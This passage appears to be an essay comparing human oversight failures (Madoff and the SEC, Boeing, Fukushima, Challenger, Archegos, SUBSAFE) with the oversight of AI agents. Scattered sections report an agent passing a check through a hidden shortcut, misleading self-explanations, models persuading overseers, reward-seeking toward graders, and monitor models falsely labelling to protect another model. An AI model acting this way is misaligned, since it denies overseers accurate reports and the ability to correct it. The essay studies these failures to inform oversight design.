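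Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows. If it could tell the user which code it had, she would approve only the two good combinations, and the expected value would rise to 2. But in some cases, giving the human only part of the missing information, or giving the AI less information, makes it best for the AI to defer less often. Limited communication can have the same effect. These results assume a single decision and a human with unlimited attention, so they leave out the overload that matters most in Aghion and Tirole's model.

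Carey and Everitt address the overseer's knowledge through their vigilance requirement, which comes close to a duty to keep her informed but is weaker, because she can meet it by deciding well with whatever information she has. In the earlier example of an act worth +10 or −10, an overseer who is told nothing about the act expects 2 from continuing. She therefore counts as vigilant if she lets it proceed, even though four such acts in ten will harm her. If the system tells her which kind of act it is, she stops the harmful ones and expects 6. More information also lets a vigilant human ask for shutdown less often, so a useful system would need to provide it.

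### The SEC and Bernard Madoff

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had the legal power to inspect Bernard Madoff's investment firm. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. By the time he confessed in December 2008, the fraud had reached tens of billions of dollars. The SEC's inspector general then investigated why the agency had missed it. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told a Senate committee that since 1992 the SEC had received six substantive complaints and conducted three examinations and two investigations.

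Some of the complaints about Madoff were very specific. The investment analyst Harry Markopolos sent the SEC versions of the same complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, including impossibly steady returns. In 2003 a respected hedge fund manager questioned whether Madoff was trading options in the volume he claimed. In 2004 the SEC found emails in which employees of another firm had worked out, step by step, why he must be misrepresenting those trades.

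The SEC could have settled the matter by checking Madoff's trades against somebody else's records. Its staff came close several times.

| Inquiry | What the staff did | What they failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Got clearing-house records from Madoff | Ask the clearing house itself |
| 2004 examination | Drafted a request to an industry regulator for trading data | Send it, because they thought the data would take too long to review |
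| 2005 examination | Asked a financial institution about trades Madoff said it had cleared, and learned that there were none | Follow up |
| 2006 investigation | Learned that Madoff had held no options on a particular date | Follow up |

Madoff gave investigators his clearing-house account number in 2006 and expected them to expose him within days. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later told the inspector general's office, according to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*.

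A follow-up review, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), found that the examiners did not understand how Madoff's firm executed, cleared and settled its supposed trades. Both teams lacked people with the expertise to spot fraud. They concentrated on *front-running*, in which a broker trades ahead of a customer's large order. Front-running would have been illegal and would have explained the steady returns, but that explanation assumes the trades were real.

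Other investors had no power to demand documents from Madoff, but Kotz reports that many saw the same warning signs and decided not to invest. The SEC could have demanded documents but did not understand what to ask for. Kotz found no evidence that personal or financial ties had influenced the inquiries, so the case does not look like regulatory capture.

Supervisors had also discouraged further investigation in some cases, Senator Christopher Dodd said at the hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010). According to The Washington Times (2009), Kotz said that junior and mid-level staff had been "too trusting" and had too little support from supervisors when they had concerns. These problems and the staff's lack of understanding probably made one another worse. An examiner who is unsure how trades settle will find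 it hard to insist that a famous financier is lying, especially if her supervisor wants to close the case.

The warnings also look clearer in hindsight. The SEC receives hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals a year, and the head of its examinations office said it had few examiners for the number of firms it oversaw. The overloaded principal in Aghion and Tirole's model faces a similar difficulty. But workload does not explain why staff who had already asked an outside body for information ignored the answer. The inspector general's consultants repeated parts of the examinations using independent records and showed that the records would have revealed the fraud.

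The failed inquiries also helped Madoff continue a fraud they could not have detected. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined his firm, and Kotz found that this reassured them. A clean safety test could mislead people about an AI system in the same way if the testers would not have recognised a failure.

### Whether people can follow what AI agents do

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that all oversight depends on being able to detect failures. They distinguish reviewers who make occasional mistakes from reviewers who do not understand the system well enough to recognise a particular kind of failure. Another review may catch an occasional mistake, but it will not help if the next reviewer has the same gap in understanding, as the SEC's repeated examinations of Madoff illustrate.

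Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of oversight that multiplies the share of activity reviewers cover by the share of failures they detect and the share of those they correct. If reviewers cover 90 per cent of an AI agent's work, recognise half the failures they see and correct 80 per cent of those, they correct 36 per cent of all failures. Covering all the work would raise this only to 40 per cent, while recognising every failure they saw would raise it to 72 per cent.

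Speed is a separate obstacle. A person cannot supervise a car's fuel injection in real time, but engineers can build in safe limits. Such limits are much harder to specify for an agent that works in many settings. Manheim and Homewood give the example of language models that change code in complex software. Automated tests can check the result, but they think it makes little sense for a person to watch the changes in real time, because even the software's developers often don't know what effects a change will have.

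People can easily miss an AI agent's failure even after the work is finished. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an example from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, conducted for the research institute Data & Society. Researchers there asked an AI agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

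Checking the agents' method takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents worked together to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading at 240 words a minute. An overseer could ask the agents to explain what they did, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong. Relying on them would repeat the SEC's mistake of getting the clearing-house records from Madoff rather than from the clearing house.

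Watching an agent while it works is harder still, because the overseer has to interpret the same kind of information before the agent moves on. Developers often respond by adding pause buttons and requests for approval, which are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. A user who can't tell when to press the button is like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, and may approve everything. Passi and Singh add that more reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent when failures are rare.

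Neither work measures how often people lose track of AI agents. Manheim and Homewood reviewed existing research and ran no experiments, and the laboratory's researchers mostly examined the agents' work after the agents had finished. The fly case shows that a correct answer can hide a bad method, but not how often this happens.

Passi and Singh recommend showing overseers a few informative signs instead of everything the agent does. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher checked a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as the fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. But the graph could still look right if the agent had matched every label to the wrong video frame, which can happen because some programming languages count from zero and others from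 one. A quick check, like the SEC's search for front-running, finds only the kinds of failure somebody thought to look for.

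## Regulators who come to serve those they regulate

Clearer signs of failure help only if the overseer is willing to act on them. The SEC missed Madoff's fraud largely through ignorance, but a regulator can know an industry well and still favour it over the public. *Regulatory capture* is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

Critics often allege capture when regulation fails in a way that suits an industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose a stricter definition. An industry captures regulation when it deliberately and repeatedly directs the rules, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

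1. say what the public interest requires, in terms that others could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

People disagree about what the public interest requires, so Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests looking to the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Capture would then mean that an industry has pulled policy away from what a statute intended.

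Intent is usually harder to show. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who later became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. Olney predicted that as the commission aged it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. An industry's benefit doesn't prove intent either, because it can come from a regulator's mistake or from a good rule that happens to suit the industry. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real capture, but they think people now more often see capture where there is none.

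Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose an inspectorate could prevent 100 deaths a year, but the industry's influence reduces this to 60. This is *weak* capture, because the public is still better off with the inspectorate. Under *strong* capture, the public would do better to abolish or replace the regulator. Early writers worried mainly about industries that wanted regulation because it kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add *corrosive* capture, the form that makes a company harder to correct, in which an industry gets a regulator to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them.

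### Rewards, expertise and a shared outlook

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation from politicians in return for votes and money, and that it works mainly for the industries' benefit. He thought one could infer a regulation's real purpose from who gained by it, the kind of inference that Carpenter and Moss reject.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled the exchange more closely in 1991, using a regulator who may discover that a firm's costs are low. If the regulator tells the legislature, the firm loses some of its profit, so the firm will pay for silence. Suppose silence is worth 100 to the firm. Because open bribery is illegal, the firm has to use indirect favours such as job offers, and spends 2 for every 1 that reaches the regulator. The most it can offer the regulator is therefore a benefit of 50. The legislature can outbid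 the firm by paying the regulator slightly more than 50 to report the evidence. The legislature can also change the rules so that silence is worth less to the firm. If silence is worth only 40, a reward of just over 20 is enough. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the threat of capture is a reason to reduce what firms stand to gain from regulatory decisions.

A regulator that wants nothing from an industry may still depend on the industry's knowledge. The industry often has the best data and the most experienced engineers, and may be the only source of both. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the industry then has real authority over decisions that formally belong to the regulator. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this dependence becomes capture only when the industry uses it to steer the regulator away from the public interest.

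In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak describes *cultural capture*. Regulators who deal with an industry every day may adopt its assumptions and vocabulary, and may not notice, until they find it hard to imagine another approach. Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard as other kinds, so a change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harms the public and firms set out to bring it about.

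### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered new flight-control software, MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the MAX in March 2017 as a new version of a design dating from 1967.

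The FAA lacks the staff and specialised knowledge to check every part of a new aircraft itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf. Boeing paid these representatives and employed their managers. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that some representatives had failed to give the FAA important safety information. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The report attributed the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to regulatory capture.

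The public interest in this case is clear, since an airliner should be safe, but Boeing's intentions are harder to interpret. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, investigators found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and concealed MCAS from pilots. This suggests deception more than capture, because a company has less need to deceive a regulator that already serves it. Career FAA officials gave better evidence of capture, describing cases in which their managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's behest.

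Error also played a large part. The House committee's staff found that Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. An independent FAA inspector with the same documents might have missed the danger too. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The committee's staff replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system must be flawed. That is reasonable, but flawed rules can result from bad judgement as well as industry pressure. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. The evidence that the FAA depended on Boeing is strong, but it is less clear how far capture, rather than error and concealment, caused the crashes.

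### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. A commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. In a ten-year review, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) quotes the parliamentary commission's criticism of "the manipulative management culture at TEPCO", which had a large influence on the regulators.

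The parliamentary commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulators did not make TEPCO prepare for this. In the 1990s, regulators had considered requiring plants to be ready for a long power failure, and had asked the operators to help write the justification for leaving this requirement out of the rules. The main safety agency also belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power.

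The request to the operators is unusually direct evidence that the agency depended on them. The parliamentary commission also described TEPCO as working to weaken regulation, which is some evidence of intent. But the ministry had its own reasons to support nuclear power, so the agency could have shared TEPCO's outlook without TEPCO's influence. Both organisations also seem to have believed that a severe accident was very unlikely in Japan. The commission's description of TEPCO's governance as "bureaucratic, lacking autonomy and a sense of responsibility" fits an organisation that failed to think about the danger at least as well as it fits one that knowingly put profit above safety.

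### Two sets of examiners for the same banks

Investigators studied Boeing and Fukushima because people died, so those cases cannot show how often regulators are too lenient or why. Bank supervision in the United States allows a better comparison because state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered banks since the mid-1990s, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two groups rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Because the schedule was fixed in advance, the results do not merely reflect risky banks choosing lenient regulators.

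Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Federal examiners made most of the downgrades, and state examiners made most of the upgrades.

| Type of state-chartered bank | Share of downgrades by federal examiners | Share of upgrades by federal examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Federal Reserve System | 73% | 35% |
| Other banks | 60% | 46% |
| All banks in the sample | 62% | 45% |

The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for a bank's management, where examiners have most room for judgement. Leniency also seems to have delayed correction. Banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners had were more likely to get into severe difficulty later, and an increase of one standard deviation in the gap was associated with a 40 per cent higher likelihood. Agarwal and colleagues do not treat this as proof that leniency caused the trouble. They found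 no evidence that federal strictness reduced the growth of lending, at least in the short run.

The local economy had the strongest influence on how lenient state bank examiners were. When local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50 per cent wider, perhaps because state regulators wanted to protect local jobs and lending. States that spent less on training examiners were also more lenient. The evidence points less to capture, although state examiners work close to the banks they inspect and banks pay fees to state regulators. Measures of corruption in state government mostly had no clear relationship with leniency.

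Agarwal and colleagues also tested the *revolving door*, the idea that regulators go easy on firms that might later employ them. They used examiners' online CVs to estimate how many had moved into finance. States where more examiners did so had stricter regulators, possibly because banks wanted to hire the most capable examiners. In a 2012 draft, they wrote that capture could explain some of the differences between states, but the abstract of the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports no support for regulators' self-interest as the cause.

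By Carpenter and Moss's test, a state regulator who spares a bank to protect local jobs has not been captured, even though the bank benefits. But the study does not rule out capture. The CVs show only the jobs examiners took, so the study could not measure the influence of jobs they hoped for. State examiners were especially lenient towards large banks, which pay higher fees, though they also employ more people and are harder to understand. Because the study compares two groups of regulators, it also could not detect an outlook that both groups shared with the banks.

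### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960, about a month after joining the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Frances Kelsey received an application from the William S. Merrell Company to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The company expected quick approval. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey judged the safety data inadequate and declared the application incomplete, so the 60 days started over each time the company resubmitted it.

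Merrell contacted Kelsey and her superiors about fifty times to press for approval of thalidomide. In early 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage, and concluded that the company had not been frank with her. She then asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in Germany connected the drug with severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. Only a small number were American, and those cases came mostly from samples that Merrell had already given to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials, which Kelsey had no power to prevent.

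Merrell tried and failed to influence its regulator, so the case helps show what can protect an overseer. Kelsey had a doctorate in pharmacology as well as a medical degree and could judge the data without relying on the company's account of them. Her superiors supported her. The law also made the company responsible for showing that its drug was safe, so she did not have to prove it dangerous. Without the power to keep restarting the review period, she would have had to make a formal case against the drug before the evidence existed.

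Kelsey is famous partly because she turned out to be right. She did not know about the birth defects when she first refused the application, and the same caution would have kept a valuable drug from patients. Congress nevertheless strengthened her position in 1962, when it ended automatic approval and required companies to show that new drugs worked.

### Influence without money or careers

Soares and colleagues require that a corrigible agent not try to manipulate its programmers, and a company that captures its regulator breaks the equivalent rule. Their condition and Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture both depend on intent. Intent matters when investigators are deciding whom to blame, but an overseer is no safer if her judgement has shifted by accident. For example, if a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and people rate confident explanations more highly,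 the model may learn to reassure its overseers without aiming to mislead them.

Laffont and Tirole's route to capture requires an overseer who wants something and an agent who can supply it. A model has no jobs to offer and usually no money of its own, so this route mostly doesn't apply to the model itself, but it does apply to the people around it. A safety engineer who owns shares in her employer may lose a lot if she delays a profitable model, much as Boeing's representatives depended on Boeing for their salaries. A developer could apply Laffont and Tirole's remedy of reducing the stakes by making sure that the people who approve a release gain nothing from it.

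Regulators' dependence on the expertise of those they regulate carries over more easily to AI oversight because it needs no reward. An AI system that can also persuade its overseers has another way to influence their judgement.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well leading models and skilled humans persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had helped choose the topics and researched them in advance. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters.

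The models seem to have had the advantage because they could supply more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers coached 43 of the debaters and limited a model to roughly human length and speed, the debaters and the model did equally well. In another experiment, an unrestricted model was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

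Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could try to persuade the people who audit them, but they did not test it. Their participants were members of the public, who had nothing to lose by changing their minds, and the models had instructions to persuade. An auditor usually knows more about her subject and may have to answer for her decision. Knowledge gave some protection in the experiments, where the models' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones.

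Developers could limit how much and how fast a system writes to its overseers. This might make the system less persuasive, but it would also leave the overseers less informed.

A system may also learn to care about its grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

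The grader in that experiment had not been captured, since the models adapted to its preferences and did nothing to change them. But a model trained to earn good marks has an incentive to influence whoever awards them. That incentive is grounds for suspicion, though Carpenter and Moss warn against treating a motive as proof. To show that training produces something like capture, researchers would need to find models that try to change their graders' judgement.

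### Monitors that resemble what they monitor

An AI model that oversees another may share its outlook from the start, whereas the regulators Kwak describes acquire an industry's assumptions through years of contact. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both have the same *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Two different models from the same developer may also have learned similar values from similar training.

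Shared weights can undermine a second check even if neither copy favours the other. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful action in ten. A second monitor whose mistakes were unrelated would miss a tenth of those, so only one harmful action in a hundred would get past both. If the second monitor missed exactly the same actions as the first, one in ten would still get through.

A shared outlook can also make a monitor less honest. This seems to have happened in the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, where Claude models gave false labels to protect another model's refusals. Nobody offered the models anything. The protected model did not try to influence them, so the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, but a developer that relied on the labels would still have made the wrong correction.

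A monitor from another developer would have different weights and might have different values. It could still have been trained on much of the same text, so its independence would need testing. How developers combine monitors also matters. State and federal examiners used to both inspect an American bank in each cycle, but later began taking turns. Agarwal and colleagues found that ratings became more lenient after the change, compared with those of similar banks whose supervision had stayed the same. Banks also began adjusting some of their accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due. A developer that alternated between a strict monitor and a lenient one could face both problems, especially if the system could tell which one was monitoring it.

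## Safety officers whose warnings are overruled

Even a well-informed, independent warning is useless if the person who receives it goes ahead anyway. The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built its booster rockets, advised against the launch. Their managers overruled them that night. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

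### The night before the launch

Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. On some earlier flights, hot gas had got past the first O-ring in a joint. The worst case came on the coldest launch, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was about 26°F (−3°C), and the engineers feared that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

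The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the teleconference that followed between Thiokol in Utah and NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F. Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger, and somebody pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring at 75°F. George Hardy, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said the rule might force NASA to wait until April.

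Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they realised nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the final decision. They reasoned that the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

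Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data, but Mulloy denied this. The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Nobody told the launch director or the two most senior shuttle officials that the engineers had objected, and none of the three knew that Mulloy had waived a formal launch restriction over the O-rings six times in a row.

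### The burden of proof

NASA normally expected its contractors to show that they were ready to fly. Lund testified that on that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He did not notice the change until several days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of the six booster joints held.

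The engineers should not have needed to show that the launch would probably fail. Suppose a failed launch would cause a loss of 1,000 units, a delay would cause a loss of 10, and waiting would remove the danger. If the chance of failure is *p*, launching has an expected loss of 1,000*p*, so it is better to wait whenever *p* is above 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. An organisation that launches unless its engineers can show that failure is more likely than not has set the threshold at 50 per cent, and will overrule every justified warning when the chance of failure is between 1 and 50 per cent.

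| Chance of failure | Expected cost of launching | Cost of delay | Better choice | Choice under a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 10 | Launch | Launch |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | Delay | Launch |
| 20% | 200 | 10 | Delay | Launch |
| 60% | 600 | 10 | Delay | Delay |

Small risks also add up. If each of six joints has a 98 per cent chance of holding, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 11 per cent. An engineer who had to prove that a particular joint would fail could not do so, even though the launch would be far too dangerous.

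Mulloy's point about April affects the calculation. A delay of months might mean a loss of 100, which would raise the threshold to 10 per cent, still below 50. Waiting is also worth less if it removes only part of the danger. Reducing the chance of failure from 5 per cent to 3 prevents an average loss of 20, rather than the 50 prevented by removing the danger entirely.

Most justified warnings will look mistaken afterwards. When a launch has a 5 per cent chance of failure, the engineers are right to ask for a delay, but 19 out of 20 such launches would go well. A company that judges its engineers by whether the accident happened will come to think of them as alarmists.

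### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch because it looked like a typical case of misconduct, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind after reading NASA's records. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she argues that the managers made a mistake and did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives.

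Vaughan's explanation starts almost ten years before the launch. When a booster came back damaged, the engineers and managers responsible for it treated the damage as a new risk, looked for a cause, fixed it, ran tests and declared the remaining risk acceptable. Most flights had no such damage, and each new case seemed to have its own local cause. The group compared each case with what it had already accepted, so it came to tolerate more damage. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. If a group accepts 10 per cent more damage each time, eight such decisions more than double the limit, although none looks reckless.

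People outside the group had little chance of noticing. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior officials depended on each group's own summary of its work. NASA had also promised Congress frequent, low-cost flights, which discouraged the group from stopping for long tests. Vaughan thinks this pressure affected what people regarded as normal, so they did not feel they were choosing between safety and the schedule.

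On the night of the teleconference, the Thiokol engineers set themselves a tight deadline and sent charts with errors that weakened their case. They had the data for a stronger case, but nobody compared temperature with damage across all the launches in time. Two of the commission's investigators later did so and found a clear correlation. Vaughan argues that NASA was right to demand rigorous numbers before a launch, but should have accepted its experts' intuition as a reason to stop one. This fits the calculation above, because showing that a risk exceeds 1 per cent takes much less evidence than showing that it exceeds 50 per cent.

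Vaughan argues against the "amoral calculator" theory, in which managers break rules when they expect the gain to outweigh the penalty. If that theory is right, heavier penalties should help, but they would have little effect on people who believed they were following the rules and expected the flight to succeed. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the boosters, but not a catastrophe.

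The commission was harsher, finding that NASA had played down the worsening joint problem in briefings and reports. It also criticised Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them upward. Vaughan replies that the managers broke no reporting rules, but the shuttle programme's manager testified that critical problems were supposed to reach him. Mulloy had judged the matter settled at his own level. He may have been sincere, but the rule gave little protection if a manager who wanted to launch could decide whether a concern was serious enough to report.

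### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Better numbers might have helped Boisjoly, but they did not help the risk staff at Credit Suisse. The Swiss bank lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when one client, the investment firm Archegos, defaulted. The bank had financed Archegos's bets on a few companies' shares in return for *margin*, a deposit meant to cover its losses if the client could not pay. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by a special committee of directors and their lawyers, found that the bank's systems had detected the danger and that staff had repeatedly failed to act on it.

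In 2019 the bank agreed to reduce the margin on Archegos's swaps, the contracts it used for many of these bets, from an average of 20 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Archegos then added many more swaps. The bank kept the right to demand more margin at three days' notice but was afraid to use it in case Archegos left.

| Alarm | Response |
|---|---|
| August 2020: estimated exposure if Archegos defaulted was about $530 million, against a limit of $20 million | Staff distrusted the estimate because the bank had recently changed how it was calculated |
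| August 2020: loss in a simulated market crash was nearly three and a half times the $250 million limit | The bank switched to a milder scenario called "Bad Week" |
| September 2020: the loss was still nearly twice the limit | A new oversight committee discussed Archegos but set no deadline, and did not return to it for almost six months |
| January 2021: risk staff downgraded Archegos's credit rating | The bank raised the two limits to $50 million and $500 million |
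| February 2021: engineers calculated that the rules for Archegos's other trades would require $3 billion more margin | The head of the business's own risk unit asked for a gentler set of rules, which would require about $1.3 billion |

Archegos ignored Credit Suisse's gentler proposal on margin. In the two weeks before Archegos defaulted, the bank returned $2.4 billion of margin to it. Both the business side and the risk department approved the payments.

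A junior risk analyst warned his supervisor that a salesperson still learning the job was running the business's risk unit. The salesperson had previously managed the bank's relationship with Archegos. When the risk department proposed asking Archegos for another $1 billion, the business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Senior risk staff did not back their junior colleagues with any urgency. They seem to have wanted proof that Archegos would fail before they would risk losing it as a client.

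Credit Suisse's committee found no fraud or ill intent among the staff, which fits Vaughan's account better than the amoral calculator theory. But it found people who had all the information they needed and still put short-term profit first, so the bank's failure was less innocent than the one she describes at NASA. The committee recommended that the bank "treat limits as limits", and the bank introduced strict deadlines for correcting breaches. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* reports that the bank also ousted nine executives and recouped about $70 million in pay.

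### Whether strong risk officers reduce losses

Both cases are well known because they ended badly. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies, regardless of their results. They scored each company on the standing of its risk managers, based on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the directors overseeing risk had worked in banking, and how often those directors met.

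Companies with high scores in 2006, before the financial crisis, held fewer risky mortgage securities and had a smaller share of bad loans in 2007 and 2008. Between 2000 and 2008, an increase of one standard deviation in a company's score was associated with a drop of 0.62 standard deviations in its *tail risk*, measured by how far its shares fell on the market's worst days. The published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) covers 1995 to 2010 and also links higher scores to higher returns on assets.

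A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also hire a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer would not be the cause of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli partly address this by comparing each company with itself over time and using its score from the year before. They also use a statistical method designed to allow for past risk affecting both the score and later risk. These steps make this explanation less likely but cannot rule it out, because a bank's attitude to risk can change.

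Other researchers found less benefit. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* that setting up a risk committee did not, on average, reduce a bank's risk. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) argue in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that chief risk officers even encouraged banks to buy new and untested derivatives, because the officers wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk. In a University of Toronto article, Pernell also suggests that other managers became less careful once somebody else was in charge of risk.

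These findings are compatible if a risk officer's standing matters more than whether the post exists. Credit Suisse's investment bank had a chief risk officer, who co-chaired the committee that discussed Archegos. A bank would get some credit on Ellul and Yerramilli's score for creating such a post, but more if the officer was among its best-paid executives. But pay is only a rough measure of whether anyone listens to the officer, and a powerful officer who shares the traders' aims may do more harm than a weak one.

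### Technical authority in the submarine service

The US Navy gives people who are not responsible for the schedule the power to refuse. It created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. During *Thresher*'s last maintenance period, a shipyard tested 145 of about 3,000 pipe joints, on the condition that testing did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent of the tested joints were substandard, which suggests that the whole submarine may have had more than 400 substandard joints. The Navy believes at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room.

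Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan described the programme to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). It divides responsibility among three independent groups. Programme managers handle cost and schedule, technical authorities set the engineering standards, and a safety office audits the work. If part of a submarine does not meet a standard, only a technical authority can approve the exception, so a programme manager who is behind schedule cannot waive the standard.

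SUBSAFE also puts the burden of proof on those who want to sail. Workers must record and sign for their work, and the Navy will not certify a submarine without those records, however well it was done. The official who signs the certificate must first discuss and resolve any dissenting opinions. At Thiokol, by contrast, the four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Boisjoly did not see the final chart until the next day.

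Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, the *Scorpion*, which did not have a SUBSAFE certificate. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. Submarine design and training also changed over those years, so SUBSAFE may not account for the whole drop. SUBSAFE also has an unusually narrow purpose, to keep water out and make sure a submarine can surface. An AI developer has no equally short list of things that must not fail.

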